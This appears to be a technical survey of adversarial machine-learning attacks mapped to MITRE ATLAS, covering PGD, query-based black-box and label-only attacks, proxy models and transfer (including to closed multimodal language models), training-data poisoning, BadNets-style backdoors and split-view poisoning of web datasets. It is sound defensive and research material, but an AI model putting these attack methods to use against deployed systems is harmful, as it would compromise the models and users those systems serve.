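Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

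xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings any number that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.16, the features of the linear classifier would have moved by a total of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 after the first, second and third steps. The fourth step would take the total to 0.20, and the projection would bring it back to 0.16. The adversary can repeat the process from several random starting points and keep the best result.

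To see whether PGD misses much, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five images, from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the model's errors on these were very similar. The team conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand any such method. They acknowledged that PGD might miss rare inputs that cause much larger errors. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

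### How well models resist

The same method can strengthen a model. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues express this as a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training. In 2017 their best model for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 46% of test images under PGD attack.

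Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that run together and need no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The leading CIFAR-10 model in that ranking correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images, and 73.71% when an adversary with full access to the model may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack therefore succeeds on 21% (1 − 73.71/93.68) of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images.

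Robust models do worse when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy of RobustBench's top-ranked model drops from 75.22% to 42.66% under attack. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies between 26% and 64% for robust models under attack, with a tighter limit of 4/255.

Even these figures may be too high, because the failure of one attack does not prove that a better one would also fail. *VanillaBench* names a variant of the leading CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack listed on RobustBench reduces that figure to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* are also on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

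### Estimating gradients from scores

With API access alone, estimating a gradient one number at a time takes two queries per number, or 536,406 queries for a 299 × 299 colour image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the numbers at once instead, using random noise:

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

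Each uᵢ is a random pattern the size of the image, and σ is a small number that sets its strength. The function p is the score of the answer the adversary wants. A pattern counts positively towards g if adding it raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, and negatively if the reverse happens. Averaged over many patterns, g points in the direction of the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 noisy copies of the image for each estimate, which gave them a rough direction to use in PGD in place of the true gradient.

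They tested the method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a randomly chosen wrong answer for each image and a limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The last column of the table shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for a commercial image service of the time, ignoring the service's free allowance.

| What the API returns | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
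|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all answers | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top answer and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top answer only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

If the API shows only the top answer, an adversary who starts with an image of skiers can't tell which changes make it look more like a dog. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a picture of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, keeping "dog" as the top answer. When the API gave no score either, they made one by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the answer stayed "dog". Each estimate then needs far more queries, which explains the jump to 2.7 million.

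The skiers and the dog come from the team's attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with unexplained "confidence scores". The final image looked like skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The team allowed changes to the image of up to 0.1, more than in the laboratory. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this image took about 20,000 queries.

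### Using labels alone

A year later, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made label-only attacks much cheaper. Their method works along the decision boundary.

The adversary starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise. A binary search between this image and the original then finds the boundary: the adversary tries the halfway point, keeps whichever half contains the switch, and repeats. At the boundary, the adversary adds many small random patterns u_b and records φ = 1 if the answer is still wrong and φ = −1 if it is right. The average

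(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b)·u_b

points away from the region of correct answers. (In this formula B is the number of patterns and δ is their strength.) The adversary takes a step in that direction, halving it if the answer becomes right again, and then searches back towards the original image for a new boundary point that is closer to it. Each round produces a smaller change that still fools the model.

The binary search matters because labels are informative only near the boundary. Further away, every noisy copy gets the same label, so the average gives no information about direction.

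The following table gives the median of the largest change to any colour value, in levels out of 255, after a given number of queries to models with no defences.

| Data and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong answer | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| ImageNet, any wrong answer | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| ImageNet, a chosen wrong answer | 84 | 56 | 23 |

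On ImageNet, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can find a fairly small change to the image with 1,000 queries, but forcing a specific answer still takes a median change of 23 levels even after 20,000 queries. That is well above the limit of 13 that Ilyas and colleagues set.

MITRE describes black-box attacks as generally less effective than white-box ones and says they need more queries. These results support the point about queries but only partly support the point about effectiveness. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version of HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to make its changes as small as those from white-box methods. On ImageNet, its changes were still larger after 25,000 queries. Time was not much of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 2.7 million take 25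 hours. A provider that watches for long runs of similar queries could interrupt a search well before it finished.

### Manual modification

Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) is the only form of Craft Adversarial Data known from real incidents. The adversary changes the input by trial and error, guided by what they know or suspect about the features the model relies on.

Criminals have reason to prefer it because it requires no mathematics and works through a product that returns only a yes or a no. It also suits inputs such as malicious programs, for which ε means little because a change of any size will do if it preserves the program's function. Changing a few bytes in the wrong place can stop the program from running, while adding a large block of harmless data at the end may have no effect on what it does.

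Programs can also automate this trial and error. Ilyas and colleagues describe earlier work that used a genetic algorithm to alter malicious PDF files. The algorithm made random changes and kept the promising versions until a detector classified a file as harmless even though the file was still malicious. An analyst could reasonably call this either automated manual modification or black-box optimisation. The two entries differ in whether a person or a program chooses the next change, but the victim sees much the same series of attempts.

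### What Verify Attack adds

According to MITRE, verification lets an adversary confirm that an attack works and then carry it out when they choose. They can test through an API or on an offline copy of the model. One test can also serve many attacks. If a manufacturer installs the same model in thousands of devices, an input that fools one copy should fool the others.

The value of testing an input depends on how uncertain the adversary is that it will work. Suppose one in five candidate inputs works. An adversary who uses them untested will fail four times out of five, where the victim can see it. One who can test them first needs five queries on average to find an input that works, and can then use only that one. MITRE considers this testing hard to detect because it involves so few queries.

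Whether testing is a separate step depends on how the adversary made the input:

| Method | Where the search takes place | Queries to the target before use | Is testing a separate step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box optimisation | On the adversary's copy | None | Rarely |
| Black-box optimisation | On the target | Hundreds to millions | No, every query is a test |
| Transfer from another model | On a proxy | Few, apart from any used to build the proxy | Yes |
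| Manual modification | On the target or a product that contains it | One for each attempt | No, each attempt is a test |

An adversary with an exact copy of the model already knows the model's answer when the search ends. Further testing is useful only if the deployed system treats inputs differently, for example by compressing images before the model receives them. The remaining sub-technique, Insert Backdoor Trigger, needs no search for a weakness because the adversary adds a pattern that a poisoned model already responds to.

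Verify Attack is therefore a separate step mainly for inputs crafted on a proxy. In black-box optimisation and manual modification, verification is part of the crafting. MITRE's entry on Manual Modification describes the adversary continuing by trial and error until they can verify that the input works.

### A loop across two columns

White-box optimisation fits the matrix well. The adversary obtains the model (AI Model Access, position 4), prepares the input offline (AI Attack Staging, position 13) and uses it later, possibly weeks later. Each stage depends on the one before. This also matches MITRE's warning that some staging happens offline, where defenders can do little about it.

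In black-box optimisation these stages merge. The adversary sends an altered image through the API, uses the answer to choose the next alteration, and sends that. Each round involves Inference API Access, Black-Box Optimization and, in effect, Verify Attack. In the median score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the adversary queries the target 11,550 times. An analyst who marks each technique once on the matrix will record an access step and, nine columns later, a staging step, but will not show that the adversary kept using the results of one in the other.

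Such loops also occur outside academic research. In a 2020 exercise included in MITRE's case studies, Microsoft's Azure Red Team used an automated system to keep altering an image until a new product misclassified it. In another exercise that year, Microsoft's AI Red Team combined offline and online evasion with ordinary intrusion techniques.

One defense of the matrix is that tactics describe purposes, and every query in the loop has the same purpose, to tailor an attack to the target. Access is a precondition for the queries. On this view, the whole search belongs under AI Attack Staging, even though it involves repeated queries. This answers the objection about purpose but not the one about order, since a matrix that people read from left to right cannot show a return to an earlier column.

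The weakness matters most for defenders, because black-box optimisation gives them something to watch before the attack arrives. The preparation is a long series of requests to the victim's own server, while the finished attack may be a single image. A defender who knows only that staging happens offline may not think to look for those requests. MITRE mentions in the sub-technique's description that the victim may be monitoring the API. In the tactic's description, however, it says only that "some" staging techniques can run offline, so an analyst has to open the individual entries to find out which.

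### Where the finished input goes

When an adversary uses the finished input against its target, the matching technique is usually Evade AI Model (AML.T0015). MITRE lists it under three tactics because fooling a model can serve different ends:

- **Initial Access (position 3):** the model guards an entrance. Someone who fools a face check can open an account or get into an existing one.
- **Defense Evasion (position 8):** the model looks for intruders. In a 2021 exercise, researchers at the security company Kaspersky altered malware files so that most of them got past one of the company's own detectors. They did not have white-box access, but they knew which features of a file the detector used.
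- **Impact (position 16):** the wrong answer is itself the harm, as when a car misreads a road sign.

This arrangement separates attacks by purpose well. Two adversaries may use the same mathematics on the same kind of image, one to get into a bank account and the other to discredit a product, and the victims need different responses. The order of the tactics is less helpful, because crafting sits at position 13, to the right of two of the three tactics where the input may be used. A fraudster who prepares a false face to open an account finishes staging before gaining initial access, so the steps run from right to left across the matrix.

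In some black-box attacks, no time passes between staging and evasion. For example, an adversary may keep changing a banned picture and uploading it to a website until the filter lets it through. The first successful upload both shows that the attack works and carries it out, because the picture is now on the site. If the adversary instead practises on a separate API, they can save the finished input for later, and the defender has some time to notice the practice.

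Instead of using finished inputs for Evade AI Model, an adversary may send a stream of them to make the victim gradually lose confidence in the system, which MITRE files under Impact as Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031). The same kind of search produces computationally demanding inputs if the adversary replaces the error L with the amount of computation an input requires. MITRE covers their use in Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), also under Impact. The model may answer such an input correctly, so a defender who checks only for wrong answers won't find it.

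MITRE limits both Craft Adversarial Data and Evade AI Model to predictive AI, and has separate entries for malicious prompts to language models. But the methods can also be used on generative models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* applies PGD to the images that general-purpose models accept alongside text. An analyst who filters ATLAS for generative AI will miss the entry that describes this kind of attack.

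## Building a proxy for the target model

An adversary with only query access can avoid most of the queries that black-box optimisation needs by first attacking a proxy, a model they control that does roughly the same job as the target. They attack the proxy with white-box methods, then send the resulting input to the target. MITRE divides this between two entries in AI Attack Staging. Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) covers obtaining the proxy, and Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002), a form of Craft Adversarial Data, covers attacking it and reusing the result. The attack succeeds only if an input that fools the proxy also fools the target, which researchers call transfer.

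### Three sources of a proxy

MITRE divides Create Proxy AI Model by where the proxy comes from:

| Sub-technique | What the adversary needs | Queries to the target | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Data, designs or models that resemble the target's | None | Demonstrated |
| Train Proxy via Replication | Query access | Many | Demonstrated |
| Use Pre-Trained Model | A suitable published model | None | Feasible |

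Companies often publish information that helps an attacker train a proxy. MITRE notes that their staff describe their AI work in papers and blog posts. An attacker who knows the target model's architecture and finds a similar dataset can train a fairly realistic proxy.

In replication, the adversary trains the proxy on the target's outputs. Using an off-the-shelf model takes the least work because it is already trained. MITRE's "feasible" label for this route looks too cautious, since researchers used published models to fool a commercial image service as early as 2016.

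### Training on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that replication can work with labels alone and without a large dataset. Their method has five steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** The adversary collects a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. **Architecture.** They choose a kind of network that suits the task. For images, this is usually a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters.
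3. **Labels.** They send the inputs to the target and record the label it gives each one.
4. **Training.** They train the proxy on the labelled inputs.
5. **Augmentation.** They make a new input from each existing one, add these to the set, and return to step 3.

The augmentation step keeps the number of queries manageable. The new input is

x_new = x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_k(x))

where k is the label the target gave x, F_k is the proxy's score for that label, and λ is a small step, usually 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but here it picks the next question for the target. It moves each input in the direction in which the proxy's answer changes fastest, where a label from the target is most informative. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, and the resulting proxies failed to learn.

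Each round doubles the set, so n seeds require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the team let the set double for the first three rounds and then added only 400 inputs per round, which cut the ten-round total to 3,600.

Once the proxy is ready, the adversary runs a white-box attack on it. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which needs no further queries to the target.

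### What the attacks achieved

The team first attacked a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and received a model with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not inspect. Starting from 150 other MNIST images, they trained a proxy that was only 81.20% accurate. The MetaMind model still misclassified 84.24% of the digits they altered using the proxy.

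They then repeated the attack with 100 seed digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This proxy was 67.00% accurate, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. A proxy that classifies poorly can evidently still be useful, as long as its decision boundaries resemble the target's.

The team compared neural-network and logistic-regression proxies for services run by Amazon and Google. Logistic regression is a much simpler kind of model. The table shows how many of 10,000 altered digits each service misclassified.

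| Queries used to train the proxy | Amazon, neural-network proxy | Amazon, logistic proxy | Google, neural-network proxy | Google, logistic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements to save queries | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The adversary pays for the proxy once and can then alter any number of images, whereas black-box optimisation starts again for each one.

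Several features of the experiment made it easier than an attack on someone else's product. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels out of 255, which leaves a digit readable but visibly altered. The rates include digits that the models would have misread without an attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google. The team had also trained all three hosted models through its own accounts. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google designed the service in this test for customers' own data, unlike its ready-made image classifier.

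The proxy's architecture mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest. They describe its effect as limited, but in one comparison the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. The three proxies without convolutional layers had the lowest rates, and the one with the target's own architecture had the highest.

### When a proxy works better than the target itself

Some defences make a model's gradient uninformative without moving its decision boundaries far, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradient then fails even if the adversary has full access to the model, but a proxy trained on the model's answers has a usable gradient. The team tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's output around its training examples. Defensive distillation blocked the fast gradient sign method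 when they ran the attack directly on the model, but not when they ran it on a proxy.

Adversarial training showed a similar gap when it covered only small changes. A model trained on changes of up to 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of inputs under direct attacks with changes of up to 0.3, and 38.54% when the attacks used a proxy. After training on changes of up to 0.3, these rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. The stronger training made the model more robust, so using a proxy gave little advantage.

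### A proxy with one wrong sign

The earlier linear example shows how inaccurate a proxy can be. An adversary who knew the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.4) could lower the score of 0.3 by 2.0ε, so ε had to exceed 0.15 to push the score below zero.

Suppose instead that they have a proxy in which the fourth weight is positive. They move the first three features the right way and the fourth the wrong way:

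| Feature | Target's weight | Sign in the proxy | Change to the input | Effect on the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | + | −ε | −0.5ε |
| 2 | −0.3 | − | +ε | −0.3ε |
| 3 | 0.8 | + | −ε | −0.8ε |
| 4 | −0.4 | + (wrong) | −ε | +0.4ε |

The target's score falls by 1.2ε, and the answer changes only when ε exceeds 0.25. At ε = 0.16, which was enough to change the answer with full knowledge, the score is 0.108 and the answer is still "yes".

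The attack uses only the signs of the proxy's weights, so their sizes don't matter here. A proxy with weights (3, −0.01, 0.2, −5) would classify many inputs wrongly but would produce the ideal attack. A wrong sign weakens the attack much more when the feature is influential. If the proxy had the third sign wrong instead of the fourth, the score would fall by just 0.4ε, and the adversary would need ε to exceed 0.75.

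Papernot and colleagues found a similar pattern in their networks. The proxy's and the target's gradients agreed in sign most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. Attacks transferred less well from proxies whose gradients agreed less with the target's.

### Three influences on transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a more general version of this result. If the adversary can make a change of total length ε, the target's error rises by approximately

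Δ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ

where g is the gradient of the target's error and φ is the angle between that gradient and the proxy's. With full access, φ is zero and the error rises by ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the use of a proxy. If the linear proxy has the right weights apart from the fourth sign, the cosine is 0.72, so the adversary keeps 72% of the effect. The share in the table is lower, at 60%, because the limit there applies to each feature separately.

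The size of g depends only on the target model, so a model whose output changes sharply with its input is easier to attack, whatever proxy the adversary uses.

The third influence is how much the proxy's errors depend on its particular training examples. If retraining it on another sample of similar data would greatly change its error at a given input, an attack may exploit a quirk of the proxy that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues found that evasion attacks usually transferred better from simpler proxies, which vary less.

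They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training targets on 5,900 images and proxies on a separate 5,900, without querying the targets. The simpler proxies worked almost as well with a fifth of the data. The main findings also held for Android malware, where the adversary could add features to a program but not remove any. These results support MITRE's listing of gathered data as a separate route, at least for small classifiers.

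The formula assumes that the error changes linearly with the input, which is reasonable for small changes or smooth models. An adversary also can't calculate φ without the target's gradient. They can allow for an imperfect proxy by pushing the input well past the proxy's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues note that inputs a proxy misclassifies with high confidence transfer better.

Transfer doesn't require the proxy and the target to be the same kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer between models trained by different techniques, and uses neural networks and logistic regression as proxies for targets that include decision trees.

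### Getting a chosen wrong answer

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five ImageNet networks on 100 images. When an image was altered to make one network give any wrong answer, a second network also misclassified it between 61% and 95% of the time. When the aim was a particular wrong answer, the second network gave that answer at most 4% of the time.

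Their measurements suggest that this happened because the networks had similar boundaries around the correct label but assigned different wrong labels further out. An input that crossed one network's boundary usually crossed the others' as well.

The same measurements are puzzling because the networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, and by the formula above, a cosine near zero should mean little transfer. The number of pixels may partly explain the discrepancy. Suppose a proxy for the earlier linear model with 150,528 inputs has 55% of the signs right. The cosine between the two sets of signs is only 0.1, but moving every input by one level out of 255 still shifts the target's score by 0.59, compared with 5.9 for a perfect proxy and about 0.015 for random noise.

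To transfer a chosen answer, Liu and colleagues attacked several proxies at once. They searched for an altered image x* that minimised

−log[Σ αᵢ·pᵢ(y* given x*)]

where pᵢ is the probability that proxy i gives to the wanted answer y*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network does little for the others, so the search favours patterns that work on all of them. The team built each attack on four networks and tested it on the fifth:

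| Network left out | Gave the chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

The three ResNets share a design, and the proxies for each one included the other two. That may explain their higher rates, and an adversary who knows nothing about the target's design should probably expect a rate closer to those at the bottom of the table. The altered images also differed more from the originals than in the single-proxy tests, by about 30 levels out of 255 (root mean square) instead of 23, although larger changes alone didn't improve the results with a single proxy.

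Liu and colleagues then sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. When they used a single network to make images meant to receive a chosen label, Clarifai gave 57% of the images labels unrelated to their true content, but gave only 2% a label close to the chosen one. When they used four networks, the figures rose to 76% and 18%. The team judged by eye whether labels were close. They built the proxies without querying Clarifai.

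### Transfer to current models

How well an attack transfers between image classifiers now depends heavily on the method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred published attacks under common conditions. They altered 1,000 images by up to 16/255, usually with the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the proxy. Their targets included VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design that divides a picture into patches. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer.

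| Attack on the proxy | ResNet-50 (the proxy) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the proxy but lowers it on the other two models, because the search fits the alteration too closely to ResNet-50. Momentum carries part of each step's direction over to the next, which reduces this overfitting. OPS averages gradients over many randomly transformed and disturbed versions of the image, so no single detail of the proxy has much influence. Its result on ViT shows that a different architecture alone no longer protects a model much. Wang and colleagues warn that several papers compared new attacks only with weak older ones, so reported improvements can be misleading.

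Commercial models that accept images and text are harder targets, but attacks that make a model mistake one picture for another of the attacker's choosing now transfer to them too. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP as the proxy. CLIP is a published model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. They altered each picture, again by up to 16/255, so that its numbers came close to those of a different picture. They also filtered the gradient to remove fine patterns that tend to be specific to the proxy.

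They counted an attack as successful if another AI model scored the target's descriptions of the altered picture and the other picture as similar.

| Target | Success with three proxies | Success with one proxy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14% |

The team required a similarity above 0.5 out of 1, and a stricter threshold would give lower rates. Even so, four older attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time on these three models, so the improvement is real. Using several proxies mattered much more than the filter. Without the filter, the rate on GPT-5.4 was still 39.0%. Letting the models reason before answering barely changed the results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the alteration corrupts what the model perceives, and that later reasoning can't repair the damage.

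Evidence is mixed on whether newer models resist these attacks better. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tested whether models could still match pictures with captions, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. Developers may have made some model families more robust, but robustness doesn't seem to improve automatically with general ability.

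### How closely the attack follows the matrix

Transfer from a replicated proxy follows the order of the ATLAS columns more closely than any other way of crafting an adversarial input. The adversary gains limited access (position 4), builds the proxy and crafts the input (position 13), checks it once on the target, and uses it. MITRE's case studies include an attack of this type on commercial translation services. Building the proxy still requires some back and forth, because Papernot's method alternates between querying the target and training. But those queries end before crafting begins, whereas in black-box optimisation the adversary keeps querying until an input works.

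The other two kinds of proxy depart further from that order. An adversary who uses a published model needs no access to the target until the input is ready, so AI Model Access comes after most of the staging. In the attack on Clarifai, the team could already have been carrying out the attack when it submitted its first altered image.

MITRE also spreads the materials for a proxy over several columns. Finding out which architecture a company uses is Reconnaissance (position 1), downloading a public dataset is Resource Development (position 2), and taking private data from inside the network is Collection (position 12). These columns all precede AI Attack Staging, which matches the order of the steps in an attack, but an analyst who looks only at the staging column won't see where the attacker got the materials. A company that wants to make proxies harder to build needs that information, since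 it may itself have published the data or the design.

Using a published model as the proxy also makes it harder to distinguish staging an attack from developing a general one. Yuan and colleagues optimised their pictures against CLIP alone and tested the method on 15 models from seven vendors, without tailoring anything to those models. Such pictures fit Adversarial AI Attacks, under Resource Development, at least as well as they fit AI Attack Staging.

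How much a defender can see depends on the source of the proxy. Replication leaves hundreds or thousands of queries in the target's logs, although Papernot and colleagues note that adversaries can spread them over several accounts. Gathering data may leave a download record if the victim hosts the files. A published model leaves no trace with the victim until the adversary tests or uses the result. Testing adds few queries. If each picture had an independent 44.5% chance of working, an adversary would need to try about two on average to find one that worked, or about 17 at the 6% rate for a single proxy.

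## Poisoned training data and altered models

An adversarial input exploits a weakness that a model already has, while poisoning creates one by changing either the training data or the model itself. MITRE covers the first method of poisoning in Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) and the second in Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), although the two entries overlap.

### How training data changes a model

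Suppose an adversary can add a limited number of examples of their own, a set P, to the training data. They want to

maximise A(θ*) over P, where θ* minimises Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the clean examples and P together

Here A measures how useful the trained model is to the adversary, for example by the share of stop signs it misclassifies. Poisoning puts the training problem inside the attack problem, the reverse of adversarial training. Adversaries can rarely solve the attack problem exactly, because they would have to train a new model to evaluate each choice of P.

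Adversaries can often avoid the search by adding examples of the behaviour they want to the training data. The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows why this can work. It has weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.4) and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. Suppose every input also has a fifth feature, which is 1 if a small mark is present and 0 otherwise, and no clean example has the mark. Training on the clean examples alone then leaves the fifth weight at its starting value of 0. The adversary adds examples that have the mark and the label "no", and training on each one lowers the fifth weight.

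If the other features lie between 0 and 1, their total is at most 1.3. Once the fifth weight falls below −1.3, the mark turns every "yes" into a "no", while the answers for unmarked inputs stay the same. If each poisoned example lowers the weight by 0.01 and the clean examples keep the other weights in place, the adversary needs a little over 130 poisoned examples, whether the training set has a thousand clean examples or a billion. Real networks separate the two cases less cleanly, because they use many of the same parameters for marked and unmarked inputs.

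### A backdoor from trigger to activation

The mark in this example is a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave one of the first demonstrations of backdoors in neural networks. They considered a company that pays a contractor to train its model. A malicious contractor returns parameters θ′ that meet two conditions:

- The accuracy of f(x; θ′) on the company's test examples is at least a.
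- f(x; θ′) = ℓ(x) for every input x that contains the trigger.

Here, a is the lowest accuracy the company will accept, and ℓ(x) is the wrong answer the contractor wants. The company's test examples don't contain the trigger, so the company can't tell from a good test result whether the second condition holds.

The attack on handwritten digits from MNIST went as follows:

1. The team chose a trigger that ordinary images lack. One version was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in MNIST.
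2. They copied some of the training images and added the trigger to the copies.
3. They gave the copies the label they wanted, for example 5 for an image of a 1.
4. They trained the network on the original images and the copies together.
5. They tested the network on ordinary digits, as a customer would, and on digits with the trigger.

Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong one. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data. On digits with the trigger, the network gave the chosen wrong answer at least 99.91% of the time. In a related version of the attack, the team found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

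They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on unaltered signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

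The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Eykholt's team had to search for stickers that would fool an unaltered classifier, whereas an adversary with a backdoor can choose almost any mark, including one that looks harmless.

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on unaltered speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the averages do not show. A company that checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious.

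The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a company might after downloading a free model. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The team could strengthen the backdoor before retraining by increasing the weights that fed the trigger-detecting neurons. Multiplying them by 20 cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

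The contractor in these experiments controls the whole training process. For the digit attack, the smallest share of poisoned data with which Gu and colleagues report success is 10% of the training set. An outsider who wants to poison a model trained on web data has to get the examples into the training set, and could not supply 10% of it.

### Getting examples into a web-scale dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could poison training data without access to the victim's computers.

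The first, split-view poisoning, relies on how organisations distribute large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, they often publish a list of web addresses with captions and leave users to download the pictures. Some of the websites later shut down, and anyone can buy their expired domain names. The new owner can't change the captions but can put any picture at the listed address, so later users may download different images from those the dataset's makers saw.

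| Dataset | Released | Images | Images on expired domains | Share an adversary could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an adversary could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

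To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. They served no poisoned images, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

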